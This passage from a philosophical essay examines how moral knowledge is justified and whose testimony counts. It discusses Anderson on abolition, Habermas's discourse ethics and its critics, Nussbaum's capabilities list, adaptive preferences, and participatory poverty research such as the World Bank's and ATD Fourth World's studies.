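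Contention also gave powerful people a reason to pay attention. According to Tam's account of Anderson's work, authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South responded to unrest by granting enslaved people some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a way to make formal complaints about their masters.

In *The social epistemology of morality* (2016), Anderson adds evidence from the period after emancipation. Freed people worked shorter hours on the plantations and grew food for themselves, and many white abolitionists saw this as laziness. They admired men who were their own bosses but didn't recognize the same ambition in freed people.

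### Whether the history supports Anderson

Most of this evidence comes from the struggle against slavery, and one historical change can't show how moral progress usually happens. The American case is also hard to interpret because a war ended slavery there. Many slaveholders lost their power without changing their beliefs, and white Southerners went on to build a new system of racial domination. Contention may have changed what white Southerners could do more than what they thought was right.

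Judging moral arguments only by their effect on slaveholders is also unfair, because slaveholders had more to lose than anybody else. Arguments may mainly persuade bystanders. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, which Anderson counts as contention, and sermons and pamphlets presumably helped persuade them to sign.

The British campaign against the slave trade is a harder case for her. Tam notes that its founders were white, as were most people who signed its petitions or stopped buying slave-grown sugar, and that the enslaved people in the colonies took no equal or direct part in it. She thinks that many Britons already believed slavery was wrong but went along with it because they associated the trade with national prosperity and honor, and that campaigners succeeded by persuading them that the trade disgraced Britain. The historian Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*,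 attributes the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

Anderson can reply that the victims were more involved than this suggests. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in London in 1789 and traveled around Britain promoting it. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica shortly before Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery itself, and not only the slave trade. But Tam's account shows that a movement made up largely of people who were not victims can achieve a great deal.

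Future generations, infants and animals can't protest. Animal Charity Evaluators observes that animal advocates have to win over people with little or no personal connection to the victims. If only the oppressed could correct the moral errors of the powerful, none of these groups could expect better treatment, yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle as early as 1822. Protest by the victims is therefore not always necessary, but it may still help, since laws that protect animals still allow a great deal of suffering that is useful to people.

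Another difficulty is that people also fight for unjust causes. Anderson holds that moral principles are ones that everybody could accept, and she treats mass resistance as strong evidence that a rule is unacceptable. But eleven Southern states went to war rather than risk accepting the end of slavery. If refusing to accept a rule were enough to discredit it, abolition would fail the test too. Somebody has to compare what the slaveholder stood to lose with what the enslaved person had already lost, and doing this fairly means considering both positions, as Hare and Rawls recommended. Anyone who has read Equiano's account of slavery could make that comparison behind the veil of ignorance without difficulty.

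## Universal claims and where their content comes from

Readers of Equiano had an account of slavery from a man who had lived through it. Philosophers who write moral theories for all human beings have usually heard from only a few of them. Critics argue that this undermines any claim to speak for everyone:

1. A universal moral theory claims authority over everyone.
2. The evidence for it comes from a few people.
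3. Other people have evidence that bears on what the theory ought to contain.
4. A theory whose supporters ignored that evidence has not earned authority over the people who have it.
5. So the theory has not earned authority over everyone.

The conclusion is that the universal claim is unjustified, not that it is false. Relying on evidence from a few people is not always a problem. Chemists can measure silver's melting point in a few European laboratories and apply the result in Peru, because silver melts at the same temperature there. The objection therefore depends largely on whether moral evidence varies with the people who supply it. Some defenders of universal ethics deny that their theories rest on evidence from only a few people. Others make more limited claims, for which the missing evidence matters less.

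### Asking everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics replaces Kant's private test of moral rules with a discussion. Kant had asked each person to consider whether everyone could follow a rule. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant assumed we can all imagine ourselves in everybody else's situation, which is plausible only if people live in much the same way. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as participants in a discussion. A further principle holds that, for moral norms, they would have to accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everybody followed the norm.

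Suppose an all-Christian town council wants all shops to close on Sundays. Each member could will that everyone obey this rule. But a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays would lose two days' trade a week, and on Habermas's view the council has to hear from him before it can call the rule justified.

Habermas thinks that anyone who seriously argues with other people already accepts that nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be shut out, that everyone has an equal chance to speak, that people mean what they say, and that nobody uses coercion. A landlord who gets his tenants to agree by threatening to evict them, for example, hasn't convinced them. Habermas also thinks that people argue in every society and that nothing could replace argument. He can therefore deny that his procedure came from a few people's experience, while leaving the content of particular norms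 to those who will live under them.

He uses "agreement" to mean that people accept the reasons for a norm, not that they strike a bargain. A slaveholder therefore can't block abolition just by pointing out how much money he would lose.

Habermas's procedure may have a narrower source than he hoped. He tried to derive his moral principle from the conditions of argument, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works. He later presented the principle as a hypothesis and supported it with a theory of how societies modernize. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as a more advanced stage of development. Habermas also looked for support in Kohlberg's stages of moral development, whose ranking is disputed.

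The requirement of real discussion is also hard to meet. Nobody can bring together everyone a norm affects, some of whom may not have been born yet, so Habermas lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their points of view. In the extreme case, two people could speak for all of humanity, which would be almost the same as one philosopher imagining everyone's position.

### Four conditions and the meaning of poverty

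Jaggar and Tobin have also examined discourse ethics. In *Situating Moral Justification* (2013), they ask how well a method of moral reasoning works when the people in a dispute have different cultures and unequal power, and they propose four conditions.

- **Plausibility.** The people in the dispute can find it believable that reasoning in this way gives a conclusion moral authority.
- **Usability.** They can all take part, in ways that their own communities recognize, though not necessarily as equals.
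- **No abuse of power.** Nobody takes wrongful advantage of their own power, or of other people's vulnerability, to make some views seem more or less credible than they should. Ridicule can count as abuse, and so can insisting on a style of argument that others have never learned.
- **Feasibility.** The method recommends only actions that are real possibilities for everyone involved.

If a method fails any of these in a particular context, they hold, it can't give a conclusion moral authority there.

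They apply the conditions to discourse ethics as a theory, not to an actual discussion, and their main example is poverty. Habermas separates questions of justice, which people from any culture could settle together, from questions about the good life, which make sense only within a particular culture. Poverty looks like a question of justice, but Westerners usually define it as a lack of money or goods, while some Indigenous Australians consider themselves poor if they lack kin. Defining poverty by income seems like stating a neutral fact, while defining it by kinship seems like describing a local custom.

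Jaggar and Tobin think this difference has done harm. After the Second World War, the low gross domestic product of many non-Western countries became a justification for development projects. Jaggar and Tobin think these projects destroyed environments and sustainable ways of life, and moved wealth from poor countries to rich ones. They don't blame discourse ethics for all of this, but they think anyone who relies on a sharp line between universal and cultural questions can easily rationalize such projects.

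They conclude that discourse ethics does badly on all four conditions when cultures differ and power is unequal. It is implausible to communities that credit some members, such as elders, with superior moral knowledge, and to people who have spoken in court and found that nobody listened. Religious people may find it unusable because they have to restate their reasons in terms that don't depend on their religion. If they refuse, others may treat them as sources of information rather than as participants. Powerful people have more influence over the agenda, who counts as affected, and when to end the discussion.

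Jaggar and Tobin are more cautious about feasibility, which they say nobody can judge conclusively without looking at a particular dispute. But they point to a dilemma about marriage, divorce and inheritance, which often matter most to women and minorities. If these are cultural questions, discourse ethics offers no guidance on them. If they are questions of justice, values that people regard as universal, such as human rights, will probably override local ones.

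Jaggar and Tobin also doubt that an equal right to speak is enough. The philosopher Uma Narayan recalled that many girls of her grandmother's generation blamed their misery on personal bad luck, not on the way society was arranged. Like Carmita Wood, they lacked the words for their complaint, and one person can't easily invent such words in the middle of a debate. Jaggar and Tobin think that people in this position have to develop a vocabulary together, and that an open competition of arguments makes this difficult.

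### A reply on Habermas's behalf

Jaggar and Tobin accept the ideal of discussion without domination and say that their conditions fit the commitments of discourse ethics. A follower of Habermas can therefore reply that they have used his standard to criticize discussions that fall short of it. His rules allow anyone to question any assertion, including the assertion that poverty means a lack of money. If a development project rests on a norm that the villagers it affects could not freely accept, then under Habermas's theory the norm is invalid and the project is wrong.

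Habermas also anticipates part of the criticism. His principle covers people's values as well as their interests, so that particular groups' outlooks are not marginalized. He expects participants to revise how they describe themselves and one another, and even the language they use to do so. In response to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who stressed that subordinate groups form separate forums, he accepted that a society can have many overlapping publics. The girls Narayan described could have met in one of these before they challenged anyone else.

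The theory seems to allow a village to agree to let its elders decide. But the villagers would first have to discuss the matter on terms that let a twenty-year-old contradict the elders, and the village may reject those very terms.

The reply defends the ideal much better than it defends the result of any actual meeting. Habermas says real discussions need only come close enough to the ideal, but somebody has to judge what is close enough, and it will often be the most powerful person in the room. His principle is therefore better at showing that a claim to authority is unearned than that it is earned, because it is much easier to establish that nobody asked the villagers than that everyone could speak freely.

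Jaggar and Tobin face a similar difficulty. Meira Levinson, a philosopher of education, supports many of the practices they recommend, but in *It's (Still) All In Our Heads* (2015) she objects that every real community of reasoners has imbalances of power or leaves somebody out, so philosophers still have to judge whose reasons count. She asks, for instance, whether we should reason with racists. She also thinks the demand that others be able to follow one's reasons is unclear. If following them means being convinced, the demand is too strong, and if it only means understanding them, the demand adds little to ordinary philosophical argument.

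Jaggar and Tobin have a partial answer. They are certain that slavery is wrong, just as they are certain that the earth isn't flat, although some people accept neither claim. A skeptic's own reasoning also has to meet the four conditions, and a slaveholder who ridicules his slaves' testimony fails the condition about power. This seems right, but it means that they apply their conditions everywhere. They reject a single method for all disputes but still rely on universal standards for choosing between methods.

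### The logic of "good" and the view from everywhere

In their more recent article, *Coloniality and Analytic Moral Epistemology in the Twentieth Century*, Jaggar and Tobin (2025) argue that Hare and Rawls, whose procedures ask people to imagine other positions, helped to perpetuate colonial domination. In their view, both men promoted one model of practical reasoning and disregarded the cultural settings in which people reason. Jaggar and Tobin want philosophers to show more humility and to include marginalized people in democratic discussion.

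Hare would have denied that his method relied on a few people's moral opinions, because he thought it followed from the logic of words such as "ought" and "good". In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he imagined a missionary who lands on a cannibal island and finds the islanders using their word for "good" to praise men who collect a lot of scalps. Hare thought the missionary and the islanders mean the same thing by the word, since both use it to commend people, even though they commend different people. But Hare made the islanders up, so they are not evidence about how anybody speaks. Supporting his claim would require studying the words people actually use.

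Rawls made the even bolder claim that the original position lets us see our place in society from all social points of view. Jaggar (2015) points out in *Ideal and Nonideal Reasoning in Educational Theory* that Rawls gave the people in that position characteristics that would lead them to the agreement he wanted. But Rawls later withdrew the claim to speak for everyone, and in *Political Liberalism* he presented his theory as one for modern democracies, drawing on ideas already present in their public life. The argument against universal theories no longer applies to this narrower theory, though a critic can still ask whether poor and Black citizens had much influence on those ideas.

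The charge that the two theories helped to perpetuate colonial domination concerns their effects. A critic of development policy can point to particular dams and loans, but it is harder to name anything a colonial government did because of Hare's work.

### What every community needs

Kwasi Wiredu, whose proposal for government by consensus came up earlier, tested Western philosophical claims by translating them into Akan, his first language. For example, some philosophers hold that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. Wiredu argued that Akan speakers express both "true" and "fact" with a phrase that means "what is so", which reduces the theory in Akan to the empty remark that what is so is so. If a philosophical problem disappears in translation, it may have come from the original language rather than from the human condition.

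In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), Wiredu nevertheless argued that some universals survive. People from any culture can learn one another's languages, which would be impossible if they shared no basic ways of thinking. He also argued that no human community could exist if its members had no regard for one another's interests, and concluded that every community needs a principle he called sympathetic impartiality. It requires people to show due concern for others' interests and to check their conduct by asking whether they would welcome its effects in the other person's place. He distinguished this principle from customs, such as those about marriage, which can reasonably vary.

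Wiredu holds that the evidence for universal moral claims comes from everyone who has lived in a community, not just a few people. A subsistence farmer knows at least as well as a professor what happens when neighbors stop caring whether they harm each other.

But the argument supports only the claim that a community needs some concern for some people in order to survive, which is narrower than the principle Wiredu wanted. A community can survive if its members care about one another and steal from outsiders, as the Kipsigis once did when they raided their neighbors' cattle. Slave societies have lasted for centuries while denying due concern to many of the people in them. To extend that concern to slaves and strangers, he needs a further moral argument, such as that their suffering matters as much as anyone else's.

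### Nussbaum's list

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum is more specific about what people are owed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she lists ten capabilities, things people should be able to do and be, and argues that every government should secure a minimum level of each for every citizen. They include being able to live a life of normal length, have good health, be safe from assault, form attachments, play, and have some control over one's political and material surroundings. People may choose not to use a capability. Someone who fasts for religious reasons, unlike someone who is starving, is able to eat.

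Nussbaum answers the charge of narrow evidence by saying that her list of capabilities came out of years of discussion across cultures and that she is willing to revise it. She also keeps the items general so that each country can work out the details. She says that discussions in India led her to put more emphasis on bodily integrity, property rights, employment and dignity. She notes that Western feminists have often criticized these ideas as male and Western.

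Critics doubt that these discussions had enough influence on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Okin argued in 2003 that the list reflected the outlook of an educated Western woman more than that of poor women, and she compared it with what poor people had said in large surveys for the World Bank. In 2006 Jaggar objected that Nussbaum, in justifying the list, consults other people but also decides which of their views to discount as uninformed or as the result of adjusting their wishes to what they could get. Amartya Sen, who developed the idea of capabilities before Nussbaum, declined to draw up a fixed list because he thought the choice should come out of public discussion.

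The dispute matters more for some items than for others. It is clear without a seminar in Ahmedabad that people everywhere want their children to survive. It is much less clear that governments everywhere owe their citizens the ability to enjoy recreation or to live in relation to nature, which are also on the list. If a poor woman would rank a secure title to her land far above either, a list that gives them equal standing may mislead an official who has to set a budget. A defender of the list can keep the well-supported items as universal and treat the others as proposals, which is close to what Nussbaum says she is doing with the whole list.

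### Opposing oppression without prescribing an ideal

Another way to answer the argument is to claim less. In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2018), the American philosopher Serene Khader criticizes what she calls missionary feminism, which assumes that Western societies have more or less worked out how women and men should live together, and that other women will be free once they live the same way. Some critics of this attitude have concluded that feminists should give up universal claims, but Khader thinks they can keep one, that sexist oppression is wrong everywhere. Following bell hooks, she takes feminism to be opposition to that oppression. Feminists can agree on this without having a single ideal of relations between the sexes, just as doctors can agree that malaria is bad without agreeing on the ideal human physique.

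Khader argues that opposing oppression doesn't require women to become independent of their families. Suppose a charity helps a woman start selling vegetables. Her husband then stops contributing to the household, and she still does all the cooking and cleaning. She is more independent, but she works sixteen hours a day and may have no more to eat. If local custom obliges husbands to support their wives, she might gain more by holding him to it. That could be an improvement even if a feminist wouldn't want such a custom in a perfectly just society.

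Khader's position avoids much of the difficulty about missing evidence. She says only that women shouldn't be systematically worse off than men, which requires less knowledge of how people live in different kinds of family than prescribing one kind would. But she still needs to know what counts as being worse off. She appeals to basic goods of the kind that human rights protect, so she faces a smaller version of the dispute about Nussbaum's list. People also disagree about whether some arrangements are oppressive at all, such as a marriage in which the wife is happy to obey, and Khader's definition alone won't settle who is right.

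### When agreement is evidence

Defenders of Wiredu, Nussbaum and Khader can point out that people in very different societies agree with some of their claims. How much this proves depends on how those people came to agree.

Suppose a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of five groups judges such claims correctly 60 percent of the time. If all five independently accept the claim, the odds in its favor are (60/40)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which makes it about 88 percent likely to be true. But if the other four accepted it only because missionaries from the first group taught it to them, there is only one independent judgment, and the claim is 60 percent likely to be true.

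Independence isn't enough, though. If bias makes each group right only 40 percent of the time, independent agreement among all five makes the claim just 12 percent likely. Men in societies with little or no contact have agreed that wives should obey their husbands. Men everywhere had something to gain from believing this, so they didn't need to learn it from one another. Agreement from people who lose by a rule is usually better evidence for it, provided nobody has taught or frightened them into agreeing.

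Jaggar and Tobin add that people in different groups might agree because of human evolution or similar upbringings. Women in many societies might share moral attitudes, for instance, because those societies trained them to do the same work. They also note that an intuition may have suited an earlier way of life, or may suit daily life but not a war. They conclude that even nearly universal agreement needs further argument before we can rely on it. This seems right, but some common causes are less worrying than others. If everyone thinks hunger is bad because everyone has been hungry, their agreement depends on shared biology, but each person also has their own evidence.

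The students interviewed in Brazil and Philadelphia both tolerated harmless offenses, but they may have agreed because their educations were similar. The agreement about the girl who hurt a boy is better evidence because it included people who disagreed with the students about much else.

The best-known case of worldwide agreement, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is mixed. In 1948, 48 governments voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against, but most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. People in the colonies later appealed to human rights in their campaigns for independence. Many of their leaders had studied in Britain or France, so they had not come to this view wholly on their own. But their teachers had seldom told them that these rights included freedom from British or French rule, and they knew from experience what it was like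 to live without that freedom.

Hansa Mehta, the delegate from newly independent India, was one of the few women who worked on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The draft of its first article began with the words "all men". Mehta objected that some governments might take this to exclude women, and the article now begins "All human beings".

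## Who speaks for the disadvantaged, and how theorists have worked with them

Hansa Mehta could object to "all men" because she sat on the commission that drafted the declaration. Her father had been chief minister of the princely state of Baroda, and she had studied in England at a time when most Indian women couldn't read. Her background didn't make her wrong about the wording, but when a committee or a theorist wants to hear from a disadvantaged group, those who can get there to speak for it are often its least disadvantaged members.

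### The women Friedan left out

In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), the American writer Betty Friedan attacked the psychologists, educators and magazine editors who told women they could find fulfillment only as wives and mothers. She called the unhappiness of suburban housewives "the problem that has no name". Her research began with a questionnaire that 200 women answered fifteen years after graduating with her from Smith College, an elite women's college.

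bell hooks, a Black American writer who spelled her name without capitals, criticized Friedan at the start of *Feminist Theory: From Margin to Center* (1984). hooks said that Friedan had treated the troubles of married, white, college-educated women as the troubles of all American women. More than a third of women already had jobs when Friedan was writing. Friedan urged housewives to take up careers, but she didn't discuss who would then look after their children and clean their houses. hooks accepted that the housewives' problems were real, though she thought most women had more urgent ones.

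Friedan had accused male experts of misdescribing women, and hooks accused Friedan of the same thing. The charge holds up well. Friedan's advice to work outside the home makes sense for a bored suburban graduate, but a woman who cleans that graduate's house for a living already has such a job, and it hasn't freed her.

Someone could ask the same question of hooks. She grew up in a segregated Kentucky town, where her father was a janitor and her mother cleaned houses, but she had a doctorate by the time her book came out and may have known little about Mexican American farmworkers, for example. Criticism of this kind can go on indefinitely, because no spokesperson shares everyone's experience. It is still worthwhile, since each critic may bring in people the last one overlooked.

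### Insiders and outsiders

In her 1988 article *Working Together Across Difference*, the Indian philosopher Uma Narayan considered how people who suffer a form of oppression ("insiders") can work with sympathetic people who don't ("outsiders"). She thought insiders usually have more immediate and detailed knowledge of the oppression, including its emotional effects, but that they aren't infallible and don't necessarily know what causes it.

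Narayan recommended two habits to outsiders. Methodological humility means assuming that you may be missing something, so that what looks like an insider's mistake might make sense if you knew more. Methodological caution means taking care, when you criticize an insider's view, not to seem to dismiss it altogether. Suppose a Black professor complains that a guard asked to see her ID, and a white colleague thinks she is oversensitive because the guard asked him too. He may not know that it was the fourth time that month for her and the first time that year for him.

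This advice lets the outsider disagree in the end, which makes it more useful to a philosopher than a rule that outsiders stay silent. But it is easiest to follow when everyone can tell who the insider is.

### Who gets into the room

*Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, describes a conversation that shows why it can be hard to decide who should speak for disadvantaged people. A journalist named Helen offered to hand over a story to him because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. The story was about the kind of poor, segregated neighborhood that neither of them had grown up in. Táíwò was a professor whose parents had entered the United States under an immigration law that favored skilled workers. He writes that if he had come from such a neighborhood, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

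Táíwò thinks this happens systematically. Schools, immigration rules and prisons determine who reaches the rooms where people make decisions, so the members of a disadvantaged group who get there tend to be unlike those they are supposed to represent. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. If everyone in the room defers to whoever belongs to the right category, this leads to elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources.

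Táíwò recommends building new rooms instead, and his example is Flint, Michigan. Soon after the city changed its water source in 2014, residents reported that their tap water smelled and had changed color. The state's environmental agency said the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with scientists who had laboratories, and distributed kits so their neighbors could send in water for testing. Their results discredited the agency's report, and the campaign later led to a $600 million settlement. The emergency manager who oversaw the change of water source was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them.

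Flint is an encouraging example, but the residents and the agency disagreed about facts that laboratory tests could settle. Nobody argued that lead in children's water was acceptable. When philosophers and the people they write about disagree over what is right, they have to examine each other's reasons instead.

### Weight without deference

Tilton and Toole explain in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that deferring to someone means accepting their judgment as your own and no longer inquiring. This is often sensible, and most of us defer to climate scientists because we lack the time to learn what they know. Tilton and Toole object to a stronger kind of deference, which assumes that privileged people could never learn the truth for themselves.

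Tilton and Toole discuss a case in which a non-binary person, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman, says that marking all-gender bathrooms with pictures of mermaids and aliens is harmful. Some philosophers hold that a listener who isn't non-binary should accept this even without being given a reason. Tilton and Toole reply that a listener who does so may reach the right conclusion but can't explain it to anyone else or recognize a similar harm elsewhere.

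Tilton and Toole think standpoint theory calls for inclusion. On their view, listeners should give special weight to what marginalized people say about subjects their experience bears on, and should ask more questions when a claim surprises them, even if they are progressives. Tilton and Toole accept that oppressed people can be wrong about their own oppression, but warn that dismissing them out of hand would protect progressive opinions from legitimate criticism.

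Tilton and Toole don't say how much weight counts as "special", or what a listener should do if she asks her questions and still disagrees. If she is a philosopher, she should presumably publish her disagreement along with the view she rejects. The bathroom signs are different, because somebody has to decide what goes on the door. If the people who use the bathroom find the mermaids insulting, that is a good reason to take them down, even if they can't persuade anyone that the pictures do further harm.

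### "The poor" as a category

Even a sympathetic theorist can misrepresent people by grouping them together. The political theorist Luis Cabrera, who admits he has often written about "the global poor", now thinks theorists should avoid the phrase where they can. He argues that it treats a condition many people pass through as a kind of person, and separates those people from everyone else. He draws on the British researcher Ruth Lister, who found that people in poverty often reject the label, with some in Britain saying that the real poor live in developing countries. Cabrera prefers expressions such as "people with experience of poverty".

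The label "the poor" affects who may speak. A woman who leads a slum dwellers' federation may become better off as it succeeds, and a theorist who listens only to "the poor" would then have to stop listening to her. The label also makes it easy to forget the hundreds of thousands of Americans who are homeless on any given night. But people sometimes choose the label themselves, as American activists did in the Poor People's Campaign of 1968. Cabrera's advice is therefore more useful to outsiders than to movements describing themselves.

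### Wanting too little

Listening to people is most difficult when hardship has shaped what they want. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Amartya Sen argued that people who have gone without for a long time may learn to want very little, so a theorist who measures well-being by satisfaction will conclude that they are doing fairly well. He cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, though there was no sign that the widows were healthier. A doctor could check these answers, but it is harder to know what to do when a woman says she is content with her marriage or her wages.

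Nussbaum uses the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. The owners paid women less than men and never promoted them to the better jobs, and Jayamma didn't protest. Nussbaum holds that a woman's acceptance of such treatment doesn't cancel her claim to the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Jaggar objects that Nussbaum decides for herself whose views to discount, and the objection is strongest in this case. It isn't clear that Jayamma had an adaptive preference. She may have wanted better pay as much as anyone and known that she would lose her job if she complained.

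Serene Khader takes up this difficulty in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed under bad conditions, and would probably change after reflection and under better conditions. Many preferences that look adaptive are bargains. A mother who eats last may value her health as much as a doctor does, but if she depends on her husband's wages and her in-laws' goodwill, taking the smallest portion may be her safest choice. In that case, lecturing her about nutrition would be useless, but an income of her own might change what she does.

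Khader's account suggests that before discounting what disadvantaged people say they want, a theorist needs evidence of how hardship produced the preference and has to rule out that the person is making a reasonable bargain, which usually means asking them. It also helps to know what people in similar circumstances chose once they had better options. A theorist who can do none of this has no good reason to discount the preference.

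The theorist should apply the same standard to comfortable people. A man who grew up with servants may sincerely feel that he couldn't live without them, and his upbringing explains the feeling at least as well as hardship explains the mother's small portion. Philosophers rarely call his preference adaptive. Someone may also be entitled to act on a preference even if it tells us little about what is good for her. A theorist who thinks a wife is wrong to be content isn't thereby entitled to end her marriage.

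### Grounded normative theory

Asking people takes time and skill, and some political theorists have made it part of their method. Ackerly, Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Unearthing grounded normative theory*, name an approach that political theorists had used for decades. Grounded normative theorists collect or analyze evidence about the people concerned while developing claims about what ought to happen. Ackerly and colleagues identify four commitments that these theorists share.

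- **Comprehensiveness.** Theorists use evidence to widen the range of people, interests and arguments they consider. The evidence can come from interviews, surveys, court transcripts or existing data.
- **Recursivity.** They revise their claims in response to the evidence, then go back for more. Cabrera conducted more than 250 interviews about migration in North America and Europe, and came to see that unauthorized migrants were themselves acting in some ways as global citizens.
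- **Epistemological inclusion.** They look for people and ways of knowing that theorists usually leave out.
- **Epistemic accountability.** They try not to misrepresent the people they study, for instance by showing them drafts and discussing disagreements. Erin Baines, who worked with people abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, helped them to write and publish their own life stories.

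Theorists can start with a concept or with people in a particular place. Chris Tenove started with the idea of justice that the International Criminal Court promotes, and examined it in focus groups with survivors of mass violence in Kenya and Uganda. Genevieve Fuji Johnson started by listening to sex workers in Canadian cities, and tried not to assume that their work was necessarily exploitative. She turned to the academic literature only after learning what mattered to the sex workers.

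For contrast, Ackerly and colleagues describe the opening of a 2007 book by the British philosopher David Miller. Miller sees a report about young African men risking their lives to climb a fence into Spanish territory. He feels sympathy mixed with indignation, and thinks they are deluded about their right to enter. He may be right, but he hasn't asked any of them what they think their rights are.

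Theorists who use this method don't have to agree with the people they interview. Some have interviewed civilian border patrols and officials of India's Hindu nationalist governing party, and later rejected their views.

### Twenty thousand people in three months

The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor: Crying Out for Change* (2000) was the largest attempt to ask poor people about poverty. According to Osinski's *From Consultation to Coproduction* (2021), the researchers consulted more than 20,000 people in about 272 communities across 23 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and completed the fieldwork in three months. They used group discussions, ranking exercises and individual interviews. The Bank chose the four themes in advance: well-being, poor people's priorities, institutions, and relations between men and women.

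Participants' accounts of a good life went well beyond income. The researchers grouped them under material well-being, bodily well-being, social well-being, security, and freedom of choice and action. The Bank had commissioned the study for its *World Development Report* for 2000/2001, which counted vulnerability and powerlessness as parts of poverty. Okin compared the study with Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

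It is unclear how much of this change was due to the participants. Some observers doubted that the consultations had much influence on the Bank's report. The report's director, Ravi Kanbur, resigned before it came out, reportedly because of pressure to put more emphasis on economic growth. The method also makes some of the findings less informative than they look. Osinski notes that the guide for researchers told them to raise subjects such as risk and social exclusion if participants didn't mention them, though it also asked them to keep their own terms separate from those of the participants. A reader therefore has to find out who raised the subject of security before concluding that poor people care about it.

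### Nine dimensions of poverty

ATD Fourth World, an international anti-poverty movement, and the University of Oxford included people with experience of poverty on the team that ran their research in each country. ATD Fourth World's *The hidden dimensions of poverty* (2019) presents the results from Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 1,091 participants were 665 adults and children in poverty, 262 practitioners such as social workers, and 164 academics. The American team called its members with experience of poverty "activists", to avoid defining them by what they lacked.

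The research took more than two years and proceeded in stages.

1. People in poverty, practitioners and academics met in separate groups, usually for two days, to list the characteristics of poverty and sort them into dimensions.
2. Within each country's team, members with experience of poverty combined the lists from the groups in poverty, and practitioners and academics did the same with theirs. The team then merged the three lists into one.
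3. Members of the original groups met for two or three days to discuss the merged list, and the team revised it.
4. The six countries had produced about 70 dimensions. In September 2018, 32 delegates met for a week and reduced them to nine, which the national teams then reviewed.

The table pairs each dimension with an example that a participant gave.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Disempowerment | Parents in Bolivia without steady work have to tell their children that they can't afford to let them study. |
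| Suffering in body, mind and heart | Six of seven pupils in Tanzania collapse from hunger when their teacher has them run around a football field. |
| Struggle and resistance | A Tanzanian who doesn't know where the next meal will come from finds strength by thinking of the children. |
| Institutional maltreatment | A villager in Tanzania pays a tax to take a goat to market, and another to bring it home unsold. |
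| Social maltreatment | Neighbors don't invite an old woman to weddings because they know she can't contribute money. |
| Unrecognized contributions | People in Bolivia can knit, recycle and find ways to earn, but nobody values these skills. |
| Lack of decent work | A woman breaks stones in a Tanzanian quarry from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. for about $0.85 to $2.10. |
| Insufficient and insecure income | People in France can't pay the rent. |
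| Material and social deprivation | Pupils in Tanzania leave their shirts untucked to hide torn shorts, and a teacher punishes them for it. |

Measures of poverty already covered much of the last three, but ATD Fourth World says that no existing index includes the two kinds of maltreatment or unrecognized contributions. Philosophers had noticed some of this before. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a laborer in England would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. But the new dimensions change the theory of poverty, because maltreatment is something other people do, rather than a condition someone is in, like having a low income. If participants are right to count it as part of poverty, a welfare office that pays the correct amount but humiliates applicants is still keeping them poor in one respect. This supports Deveaux's claim that poverty involves subordination as well as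 scarcity.

According to Osinski, the French national statistics institute has also used the findings, working with participants to design survey questions about maltreatment by institutions.

The World Bank study heard from about thirty times as many people in poverty as ATD Fourth World's, but gave them much less control over what became of their answers. Osinski reports that when the ATD Fourth World teams combined their groups' lists, they could rename dimensions but couldn't drop any characteristic. This rule protected people whom academics might have overruled, but it also meant the teams didn't have to decide which characteristics matter most, a decision that officials with limited budgets still have to make.

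### A hundred interviews and fourteen categories

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, a British and an Israeli philosopher, were willing to rank forms of disadvantage. They wanted to know how a government can identify its worst-off citizens when people are badly off in different ways. For *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed about a hundred users and providers of social services in Israel and England. They started from Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities and asked interviewees what was missing from it and what mattered most.

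Wolff and de-Shalit revised the theory, adding four categories to Nussbaum's ten: doing good to others, living within the law, understanding the law, and being able to communicate independently in the language of one's country. Six of the fourteen came out as most important: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of one's senses, imagination and thought. Wolff and de-Shalit also concluded that people can be disadvantaged by risk as well as by what they lack. A tenant whose landlord can evict her next month is worse off than a neighbor with a similar apartment and a secure lease.

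They called their procedure public reflective equilibrium because it added the public's judgments and theories to those that philosophers compare in Rawls's version. They held that a theory needs changing if it "does not tie in with the way citizens behave and think".

Ackerly and colleagues object that Wolff and de-Shalit relied too much on service providers and blurred the difference between providers and the people they served. The view Wolff and de-Shalit present as the public's may be a privileged one. Peeters (2024), in *Focussing on people who experience poverty and on poor-led social movements*, adds that their work covered only two countries, but he thinks it still improved philosophers' understanding of disadvantage.

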